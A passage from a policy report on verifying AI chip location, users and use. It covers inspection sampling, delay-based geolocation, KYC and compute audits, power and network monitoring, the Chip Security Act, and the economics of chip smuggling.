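Contracts would have to change as well. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing agreements to buy computing capacity may not give operators the information they need, and that companies may have to amend them, along with customers' contracts with their own customers. An operator that had promised a tenant complete confidentiality would need the tenant's consent before filing its first declaration. New contracts could include that consent, but a large tenant already in a five-year agreement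 would have little reason to give it unless the next delivery of chips depended on it.

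## Checking where chips are, who uses them and for what

An operator that has lost 400 chips can still file a declaration whose figures add up, so someone has to check the declaration against what is in the building, who the customers are and what the chips are computing. Locating a chip is much easier than establishing what it computed last month.

Avellar and Grunewald sort the available methods by whether they check location, users or use, and include only those they think companies or the government could introduce within about a year. They rate how well each method would work against state-backed buyers, companies that buy through intermediaries, and brokers set up to divert chips. All of these would find a method rated "high" hard to evade. A sophisticated buyer might evade one rated "medium", and a moderately resourced buyer could evade one rated "low". The ratings are based on their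 own judgment, not on tests.

### Where the chips are

The least intrusive method is to check the paperwork. An auditor picks some chips at random and compares the license, the invoice, the waybill and the data center's receiving records. If the invoice lists 800 chips and the data center signed for 720, someone has to account for the other 80. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method low because a buyer can forge documents or hide behind a complicated corporate structure. They think it would mainly confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to barred customers.

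They rate on-site inspection high. The operator sends an inventory and a map of its racks before the visit, and the inspector then chooses which serial numbers to look for. A random sample is usually enough. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and the inspector looks for n of them, the chance of discovering that at least one is missing is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose 400 of the 16,000 chips at the Bergen site are gone, so f, the missing share, is 2.5 percent. An inspector who checks for 119 chips chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 40 are gone, the inspector would have to check for about 1,200 to have the same chance. Inspections are much better at detecting large diversions than small ones, which suits a rule about frontier training because such training needs many chips.

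The calculation assumes that the inspector can tell a real chip from a fake one. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case, described earlier, allege that the defendants deceived inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of the company's representatives and whether the machines work. A stronger check is to verify a running chip's identity using the cryptographic key its manufacturer built into it.

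Video inspection costs less than a visit. Fixed cameras can watch a server hall continuously, or an auditor can direct an employee who walks around with a camera. In arms control, the IAEA keeps sealed cameras in nuclear facilities, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled ones to watch missile test stands. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video inspection medium, partly because AI can now generate convincing live video. They suggest that the auditor make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras should also be able to see each other, so that any interference with one is recorded by another.

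Inspectors could also require owners to send chips to them. Under a proposal for random return requests, BIS would pick a serial number from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. If a tenth of an owner's chips had left the country, 30 requests would have a 96 percent chance of selecting at least one of them.

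Avellar and Grunewald give this method a high rating and expect little disruption, because data centers already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year. That study measured ordinary failures, and nobody appears to have tested return requests. Such requests may be harder to meet with Nvidia's newest racks, in which several chips share a board, so an owner might have to remove several to return one. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognize a genuine chip. BIS would first need the register, which it does not have.

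### Measuring distance by delay

A server at a known location, called a landmark, can send a message to a running chip and time the reply. The chip signs the reply with its built-in key, so the server knows which chip answered. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, or 200 kilometers a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

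200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers of fiber

The actual distance is normally shorter than this limit, because the chip and the network equipment take time to respond and cables rarely run straight. Since physics limits how fast a signal can travel, a fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one may just mean that the network is busy.

This works well for telling countries apart. A landmark in Singapore should get a reply within a few milliseconds from a chip in Johor, just across the strait, but a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Using several landmarks would narrow the area further.

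Measuring network delay is a poor way to tell nearby buildings apart. If an audited data center and an unaudited one are 5 kilometers apart, the round trip differs by about 0.05 milliseconds, which normal network variation can easily hide. A rule that confines training to audited sites would therefore need inspectors or equipment inside the site to confirm the building. The method also cannot find a chip that is in a crate or switched off.

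Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the method already works on the H100. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks, which are small sums for a company of Nvidia's size. They rate the method high, but this seems generous against an opponent with a government's resources, because they also describe ways to deceive it. They would use it as a first check and send an inspector when something looks wrong.

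### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which customers use to monitor their chips across several data centers. It can indicate which country a chip is in. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing checks that use communication delays between a chip and Nvidia's own servers to estimate the chip's location, starting with the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

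The software was at first optional. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia said in early December 2026 it would require the software for "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The software can track the chips' locations for audits by the US government. The requirement amounts to an end-use undertaking with a technical check, which Nvidia imposed without waiting for a law. But as announced, it does not cover data centers in the United States, and Nvidia could not tell from a chip's location whether its owner is training a frontier model.

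Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026. By early December its sponsors had the approvals they needed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Eastland notes that Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, though it had not yet done so for 2026.

News reports disagree about what the Act would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a congressional committee's press release, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the Act would not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the Commerce Secretary could waive parts of it.

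The committee's text supports the Korean account. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who says she has no legal experience, quotes the text at length. The bill as introduced required "mechanisms that implement location verification". The committee's version requires a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Periodic on-site audits would count, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option, so at its weakest the Act might produce little more than a signed statement.

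Rehman has two main complaints. The first is that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. The second is that the committee lengthened the deadlines. Commerce would have a year to introduce the basic mechanisms, up from 180 days. It would have two years from enactment to assess stronger ones and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. These are maximum periods, and Nvidia's announcement suggests that the basic mechanisms need not take a year.

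In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that the company could implement them. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has since announced that foreign customers must use its tracking software, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

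The Act covers chips sent to, or transferred within, foreign countries, so it leaves out American sites. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the license before the chip could connect. The license could in principle name an audited building and apply to domestic chips too, although Foster has not proposed using it that way.

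### Who uses them

A supplier usually begins a know-your-customer (KYC) check by collecting the customer's registration papers and comparing its name with government lists. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald would add a more thorough check, in which the supplier identifies the customer's owners, directors and parent companies, then searches a commercial database for links to barred organizations. They rate this check medium. Its result depends on how complete the database is, and it describes the customer only at the time of sale.

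A know-your-customer (KYC) audit examines whether a supplier checked its customers properly. In the proposed design, suppliers upload a report on each customer above a certain size, and computers at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) compare those reports with licenses and shipping records. If a customer received 3,000 chips but has no report, the system flags it for an official to review. The comparison with shipping records is the most valuable because a supplier that wants to avoid scrutiny might not report a customer at all.

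Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers' files should also cover data centers' checks on their tenants, so an auditor could test the Osaka operator's work as well as the supplier's. She could take 50 tenants from the operator's files, look up each one in company registers, and ask the operator how it resolved any doubts.

None of it reveals a frontier training run, since the Dutch developer in Bergen would pass every ownership check.

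### What customers say and what they buy

One way to check use is to ask whether it fits the customer's business. A small biology laboratory that rents 5,000 H100s should attract attention, as should a furniture retailer that says it is training a language model. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check low because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a company whose stated business fits the use. The check is also weak for frontier training because most customers that train very large models are AI companies, which are expected to train models.

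Audits of the computing power that a cloud company provides are more useful. Avellar and Grunewald would have the provider add up each customer's use from its billing and allocation records with this formula:

Operations = peak speed × utilization × running time × number of chips

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer actually achieves. Suppose a customer's bills show 6 million H100-hours over six months. At 40 percent utilization, that comes to:

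989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 × 6,000,000 ≈ 8.5 × 10^24 operations

This is just below the limit of 10^25 in the draft schedule. At 20 percent utilization the total would be 4.3 × 10^24, while at 60 percent it would be 1.3 × 10^25, which is over the limit. The auditor can't tell from the bill alone whether the customer exceeded the limit, but knows which customer to ask. Records of how busy the chips were, or how much power they drew, would narrow the range.

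Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits medium and consider them new because no export rule uses them yet. They suggest that cloud companies share information about large customers, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer could otherwise split its work among several providers. They propose that providers report twice a year, which may be often enough to enforce a cap on a customer's total use but not to catch a 90-day training run while it is under way.

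Billing records also don't separate training from inference. A developer that owns its data center doesn't bill itself, so an auditor would need its internal job records, which the developer has more freedom to alter.

### Showing that a site is not training a frontier model

An unaudited site would have to show that something did not happen there, and an audited one that it ran nothing beyond what it declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, break this problem into four claims that an inspector would have to verify:

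- The declared computing took place as described.
- It complied with the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- There are no other large groups of chips.

Someone who wanted to break the rules would cheat in whichever way inspectors were least likely to catch. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data center, the chance of detection would be about 20 percent, and money spent on catching more false declarations would be largely wasted.

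They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. They limit their analysis to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, which matches frontier training fairly well. They drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and did not test the system.

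**Power.** Busy chips draw much more electricity than idle ones, so meters can show that a site is working harder than its operator claims. If the Bergen operator declared that 14,000 of its chips were idle in April, but the site drew almost as much power as in March, when all of them were busy, an inspector would want an explanation. The meter readings would not show whether the chips had trained a model or answered customers' questions.

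The pattern of power use may be more informative, because the thousands of chips in a large training run compute and then wait for one another at the same time. Meta reported in 2024, after training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, that such pauses can make a data center's demand swing by tens of megawatts. Meta knew what its chips were doing, so this did not test whether an outsider could recognize training. Operators also have good reason to smooth out these swings, which strain the electricity grid.

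To use power as evidence, an inspector must know how much power the declared work should have used. Baker and colleagues list estimating this as an unsolved problem. If the estimate were wrong by 5 percent, 800 of the 16,000 chips in Bergen could be doing something else unnoticed. On the assumptions used earlier, 800 B200s would perform 10^25 operations in about 158 days. Power measurements could rule out a secret run on most of the site, but not a slower one on a small part of it.

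**Network traffic.** Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that serve separate customers. Baker and colleagues would use network taps, which copy some of the data passing between machines, to record a random sample and check whether it fits the declared job. The operator would worry that someone might use the tap to steal its model, so both sides would have to inspect the design and limit what information can leave the building. Baker and colleagues say engineers could add some versions to existing chips, while the strongest would need new hardware beside the chips. Both the taps and the method for analyzing their data still need development.

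**Limits on links.** An agency could restrict the connections between machines instead of watching the traffic. A model with a trillion parameters produces about two terabytes of updates at each training step, at two bytes per parameter. Sending them over a single link takes 40 seconds at 400 gigabits a second but 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, the speed of the Bergen site's backup line to Stavanger. Real systems send data over many links at once, but a run with 50,000 steps would take about two and a half years if the updates from every step had to cross that line before the next step could begin.

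Limiting link speed would suit the proposal quite well. Unaudited sites could continue to serve customers over slow links, while audited ones could have the fast links that training needs. Scher and colleagues include such limits in their draft agreement, though they base them on the algorithms of 2025. Training methods that exchange updates less often would weaken the restriction, as would reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating answers. Serving the largest models efficiently also requires fast links, so the limit would make unaudited sites less efficient at it.

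A chip could produce a certificate stating which code and data created a particular model, and sign it with a key that the operator cannot read. An auditor could then check the certificate without relying on the operator's logs. Baker and colleagues mention a limited version that developers have already built and published. They also report that the UK's AI Security Institute has worked with the developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test AI models on secure hardware, aiming to keep both the model and the test confidential. That pilot concerned how outsiders can evaluate a model, and it did not show that the hardware could reveal an undeclared training run.

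A signed record is only as reliable as the chip's security, which has a mixed history. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for this kind of protection. Some flaws can't be fixed after the chip is manufactured. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so an agency can't assume it could correct a bad design later.

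**Re-running samples.** A developer normally saves copies of its model throughout training. An auditor could choose some of these at random, repeat the next stretch of training on her own secure computers, and check whether she gets roughly the same result. Suppose the illustrative 90-day run saves a copy every hour, or 2,160 in all. If the records for a tenth of those hours were false, an auditor who re-ran 20 hours chosen at random would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of the false ones.

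Those 20 hours are less than 1 percent of the run, but they amount to 650,000 H100-hours. An auditor with 300 H100s would need three months to check them. Checking ten-minute stretches instead would cut this to about two weeks.

In 2021, researchers led by Hengrui Jia tested a way to check training records on small image-recognition models. The trainer saved the model's state and the order of its data at intervals, and a verifier repeated some of the steps to check that they led from one saved state to the next. Records of real training passed, but in 2022 another group showed that it could produce false records that also passed, with less computation than real training. Baker and colleagues say further tests could counter such forgeries. No experiment of this kind has been run at close to frontier scale.

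Re-running also checks only the job that the developer declared, so an inspector would have to count the total chip-hours used as well. If the records for Bergen show 30 million B200-hours and the re-run samples suggest that the declared model needed only 20 million, the developer would have to explain the other 10 million. It may have used the chips inefficiently or trained something else.

Baker and colleagues conclude that, without much more research, a government determined to cheat could probably get around both the chips' own security features and the external devices. The same methods would give better assurance about an ordinary company that has customers, lenders and future chip supplies to lose, but nobody has measured how much better.

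### People who know what a site is doing

Training a frontier model takes many people, and some of them know where the training is happening. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews the layers closest to ready, since they need no new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the company.

The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines and bar employers from retaliating against them. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have to set up a secure reporting platform within 120 days, and credible reports would lead to an investigation within 60 days. For a penalty like the $140 million settlement of July 2025, the reward would be $14 million to $42 million, which few employees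 would earn by staying quiet. But the rewards come from export fines, so an engineer who reported an unapproved training run in Texas would get nothing unless Congress also set a fine for unapproved training.

Inspectors stationed at a site could learn similar things. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing them alongside the staff of laboratories and data centers, where they could question employees and examine equipment. It argues that unapproved training would then be extremely difficult to hide. That seems plausible at sites the inspectors know about, but their presence there does not help check the last of the four claims, which concerns undeclared groups of chips.

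### Continuous inspection in the drafted agreement

The chip-use article of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement combines most of these methods. Governments would accept continuous verification at every site with more than 16 H100s or the equivalent. A technical body would choose verification methods from a list that includes resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, controls in the chips, declarations and re-running. It could also slow the chips down or limit the links between them. If it could not confirm that a site was obeying the rules, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors verify that they stayed off.

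This last provision puts the burden of proof on the operator. Under most export rules an agency must find evidence of a violation, but here an operator that can't show what its chips are doing loses the use of them. An undertaking could include a milder version that suspends large jobs at a site until the auditor is satisfied.

They consider ongoing physical access necessary for now, because owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring. They cite an estimate that secure controls on chips would take two to five years to develop, and say they know of little progress since. They point out that governments already inspect some businesses continuously. Two resident inspectors work at each American nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors present. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide.

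The draft would subject military and intelligence data centers to less intrusive checks. Governments would be unlikely to sign it otherwise, but those sites may have more than enough chips for a frontier training run. The draft also assumes that the United States and China both want the system to work.

### The inspection record so far

Actual inspections are much more limited. BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all the kinds of items it controls. The plan for private export auditors described earlier would require 70 inspections a month for every million chips, or 840 a year. Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-center chips in 2023 alone, by one estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. At the plan's rate, those chips would require about 3,400 inspections a year, more than twice as many as BIS makes for all the items it controls.

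BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, and about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. Its budget was $191 million that year and the next. The administration has requested $450 million for 2027, more than double that amount, but hiring and training inspectors is slow even with more money.

The content of the checks may matter more than their number. In 2004, GAO reviewed BIS's post-shipment visits and found that over three years officials had checked about 6 percent of the licenses for countries of concern. The officials often did not check whether the buyer was obeying the license conditions, and many lacked the technical training to judge. Some buyers didn't know what the conditions were. Unfavorable results had limited influence on later license decisions. BIS has changed since then, but a rule about AI training would depend on officials checking whether buyers obey the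 conditions, and it is much harder to judge what a data center is computing than whether a machine tool is in the right factory.

GAO also found that China restricted access. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, American officials request visits through China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges them and sends its own staff along. BIS therefore cannot arrive unannounced. For about two years before the autumn of 2022, it could not complete any checks in China.

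In October 2022 BIS set deadlines for allowing checks. If a government blocked a check on a company for 60 days, BIS would start the process of putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it more difficult. After another 60 days, BIS would move toward putting it on the much stricter Entity List. China began to allow visits again, and that December BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List. This is fairly good evidence that threatening a company's supplies can secure inspections that diplomacy could not. But 60 days is far too long for checking a training run, since a 90-day run would be two-thirds finished before the first penalty.

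### The methods compared

The table covers both people-based and technical methods. Costs are rough judgments where nobody has published an estimate. The figure for visits comes from the proposal for private export auditors.

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Do the records follow the chips to the right site? | Sales and shipping records | Low | Similar checks exist |
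| On-site inspection | Are the listed chips in the building? | Server halls | About $3,000 a visit | In use |
| Video inspection | Do the chips appear to be in the building? | Cameras or a live tour | Less than a visit | Fixed cameras in use at nuclear sites |
| Random return requests | Is this chip still in the country? | The chip itself | Shipping, spare chips and embassy staff | Proposed |
| Delay-based check | Is a running chip within a certain distance? | Software and a network connection | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Prototype, with an Nvidia version in development |
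| Ownership check | Who owns and controls the customer? | Company records | Low to moderate | In use |
| Audit of KYC | Did the supplier check its customers properly? | Supplier's files | Moderate | Similar audits exist |
| Business cross-check | Does the stated use fit the customer? | Public records | Low | Similar checks exist |
| Provisioning audit | How much computing did each customer get? | Billing and job records | Moderate | Proposed |
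| Power monitoring | Were the chips busier than declared? | Meters inside the site | Moderate | Meters exist, but the analysis is unproven |
| Network taps | Does the traffic fit the declared job? | Links between machines | High | Research |
| Limits on links | Can these chips train a large model together? | Control of network equipment | Slower service for some customers | Proposed |
| Signed records | Which code and data produced this model? | Secure features in the chips | Very high if chips need replacing | Limited version exists |
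| Re-running samples | Did the declared training take place? | Model, data and code | Under 1 percent of the run in the example | Tested on small models |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Is anyone hiding a run or a site? | Staff who can speak safely | Low, apart from rewards | Available, with a rewards bill before Congress |
| Resident inspectors | Is the site doing what it declares? | The site and its staff, continuously | High | Proposed for AI, in use at nuclear plants |

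## Could undertakings confine frontier training to audited sites?

Inspectors, cameras and meters can check a data center only if its owner has agreed to admit them or its government requires it. The strongest argument for getting that agreement through chip sales has six premises:

1. Frontier training needs chips that a few suppliers control.
2. Those suppliers, or their governments, can bind everyone who holds such chips.
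3. A license or contract can define the restricted use.
4. Someone would discover a breach before the training run ended.
5. A breach would cost the offender more than it gained.
6. The supplying governments want this, and host countries will accept it.

If all six are true, a developer that wants to train a very large model will do so at an audited site, because it cannot get enough chips on other terms and would lose by cheating.

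### Control of the chips

Huawei's chips are the most serious alternative to American-designed ones. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumes that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The 2025 figure is double the highest public estimate. Even so, Huawei's chips would together provide only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Export controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC, the Chinese foundry Huawei depends on, at an older generation of manufacturing.

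But a frontier run is also small compared with Nvidia's sales. Suppose Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to a round 10 million H100s. Four percent of that is 400,000, about twelve times the 32,500 that the illustrative run needs.

In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power, argues that a developer would struggle to use Huawei's chips for a frontier training run because many developers share the supply and many of the chips have defects. It considers large-scale training on them much more difficult, though not impossible. That assessment dates from 2025, and the Chinese government could always direct the chips to one developer. Undertakings on American-designed chips would therefore probably not prevent a frontier run that the government was determined to have. They should work better outside China, since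 Chinese demand leaves Huawei with few chips to export.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because an undertaking signed in 2027 does not bind the owner of a chip delivered in 2025. Researchers measure stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) put 1 million H100-equivalents at around 5 percent of the estimated world total. This implies a stock of about 20 million, enough for about 600 illustrative runs at once.

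Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total computing power of all AI chips grows at that rate, today's chips will make up only 16 percent of it in two years, but there will still be 20 million of them. If the largest runs grow at the same rate, to about 200,000 H100s, the old chips could support nearly a hundred such runs.

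Suppliers have some influence over chips that buyers already own. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips in one place or a few linked places, and most companies with clusters that large also want the next generation. A supplier could refuse to deliver new chips until the buyer put its old ones under the same terms. This would not work on a company that had stopped buying.

Advance notice would make the problem worse. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centers ahead of the remote-access rule. Developers anywhere could do the same ahead of an audit rule.

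### Binding every holder

An American developer that buys 14,000 B200s for a data center in Texas needs no export license, so BIS has no license to attach conditions to. Most of the best-known frontier developers are American. A regime that audited a site in Norway but ignored one in Texas would miss much of the training it was meant to cover, and would give developers a reason to train in Texas.

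Undertakings given in return for an export licence would bind only companies that export. Nvidia could choose to include the same undertaking in its American contracts. Otherwise, Congress would have to require it by law, or a state could do so for sites in its territory.

Companies that design their own chips are harder to bind by contract, because a promise made to Nvidia would not cover those chips. Google, for example, develops its own processors, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Those TPUs could support about 60 illustrative runs.

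Google does not own an advanced foundry, however, so it depends on Broadcom and on the company that manufactures the chips. Either could demand an undertaking, but Google is one of their most valuable customers. Sending the chip's design to a foreign foundry is an export subject to US jurisdiction, so BIS might also try to make permission for that export depend on how Google uses the finished chips in the United States. That would stretch export law a long way, and Google would have a good argument that BIS was using export controls to regulate domestic computing.

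Resale weakens any end-use undertaking. A regime could reasonably supervise the three major distributors that Avellar and Grunewald name, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but not every small reseller. A register of serial numbers would help, because the last registered owner would have to explain where a missing chip had gone.

So suppliers and governments could bind most large holders, but not through export rules alone.

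### Defining the restricted use

A license or contract can define the restricted use if it only has to identify very large training runs, as the draft schedule does. The most serious objection is that size is a poor guide to danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so a small company might train a dangerous model without needing an audit. This objection need not defeat the proposal, which is meant only to restrict where developers carry out the largest runs at any given time.

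### Finding a breach in time

At a declared site with good logs and an inspector who can enter at short notice, someone would probably notice a frontier training run while it was under way. A run at an undeclared site would be less likely to be noticed.

Enforcement has taken far longer than a 90-day training run. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that serves Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The company denies it. According to a government statement in Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The following month, Commerce agents and Singapore police visited the company's premises. The department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026,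 about 17 months after that visit, which was enough time for a developer to complete five 90-day runs.

Evidence has sometimes been found by chance. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) mentions an October report that used an exposed monitoring tool to link 32 restricted B300 chips to the state-owned carrier China Telecom. The US government has hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips, according to The Tech Portal, but trackers cannot detect a training run.

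Nvidia did respond quickly in Megaspeed's case, putting the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the month after the request for records. Stopping sales to a customer requires much less proof than a criminal case. An undertaking could therefore suspend large jobs whenever an operator cannot account for its chips, and let investigators establish the reason later. But Nvidia's decision did not take away any chips Megaspeed already had. To stop a run in progress, a suspension would have to cover the use of installed chips.

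### What an offender stands to gain

Chip smuggling provides the best evidence on whether present penalties deter people. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total computing power, and enough for 20 illustrative runs if one developer had all of it.

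Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. That figure rests partly on allegations that no court has tested, although much smuggling also goes undetected. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap also suggests diversion, although customs records can disagree for innocent reasons.

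**Super Micro.** In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* summarizes the indictment, which alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At the earlier price of $35,000 a chip, $510 million would buy about 14,500 B200s, roughly the number the illustrative run needs, but the shipments would have contained fewer chips because the price of a server also covers its other parts. The dummy servers mentioned earlier allegedly numbered in the thousands, and surveillance cameras recorded people using a hair dryer to move labels onto them.

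One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan, remains a fugitive. The cases against Liaw and Chang are unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and told Fox News that the alleged conduct violates its policies.

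No court or agency has publicly found that Megaspeed diverted chips. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. In November the Commerce Department added it and six other companies to the Entity List, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which, like Megaspeed, denies diverting chips. The department's stated reason was a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). Listing requires only a judgment about risk. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through the country to Malaysia, and Malaysia is looking into whether anyone sent the chips on.

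Prices help explain why people take the chance. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 internationally and that one reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October. Ignoring other costs, a smuggler could lose nearly four of every five racks and still break even. Now suppose the authorities also collect a civil fine of twice the purchase price, $1.2 million, for each rack they seize. If p is the chance of being caught, the smuggler's expected profit on a rack, in millions of dollars, is:

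(1 − p) × 2.2 − p × (0.6 + 1.2) = 2.2 − 4p

Smuggling would still be profitable unless the authorities caught more than 55 percent of the racks. The threat of prison should deter some people, but only those American prosecutors can reach.

This evidence is about rules that deny chips to China, so it only partly applies to a rule about audited sites. Smugglers earn so much because their customers cannot legally buy the same chips. Under the proposal, a developer could train a model of any size at an audited site. If the audit is cheap and quick, the developer would save almost nothing by avoiding it.

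The gain from a breach becomes large when an audit would delay or block a model. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $12 billion a year. A month's delay would cost it $1 billion in revenue, slightly more than the maximum civil penalty of $980 million on an order of 14,000 B200s. Raising the fine is one answer, but it might be better to make the developer withdraw any model it trained in breach, since this would remove the gain. Withdrawal would come too late, however, if the developer had already published the weights.

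Companies that still could not buy chips legally would have as much reason to smuggle as before. An agency that used one set of undertakings for both purposes would therefore face two very different kinds of offender, and should expect far better compliance from customers who could buy legally.

### What governments and companies want

US security officials want to keep American computing power from China. BIS says the remote-access rule prevents companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, criticizing Nvidia over Megaspeed, asked whether the company knew its client and whether it had sold to "pass-through shell companies". Bessent's questions are about who has the chips, and neither statement proposes auditing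 where American companies train.

Diplomatic concerns sometimes override even the denial policy. Global News reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and that Trump said he understood both sides. The Commerce Department added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026, and buyers will notice that when deciding whether to keep their promises.

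Nvidia says the United States cannot win the AI race unless the world builds on American infrastructure. In its view, if clouds abroad use foreign chips, the models and applications built on them will be foreign too. The company also says, in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, that US policy encourages cloud companies to win business wherever they can. Nvidia lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would end up hurting the United States. The same objection would apply to an audit requirement that covered only American-designed chips, because it would give buyers another reason to consider Huawei. The objection would be weaker if the audits were cheap, since Huawei has few chips to spare.

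Host governments want data center investment but don't want to be blamed for export control evasion. Malaysia's trade ministry says the country welcomes data centers but "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". Singapore has taken a similar position. Both positions address where chips go but not what data centers run on them.

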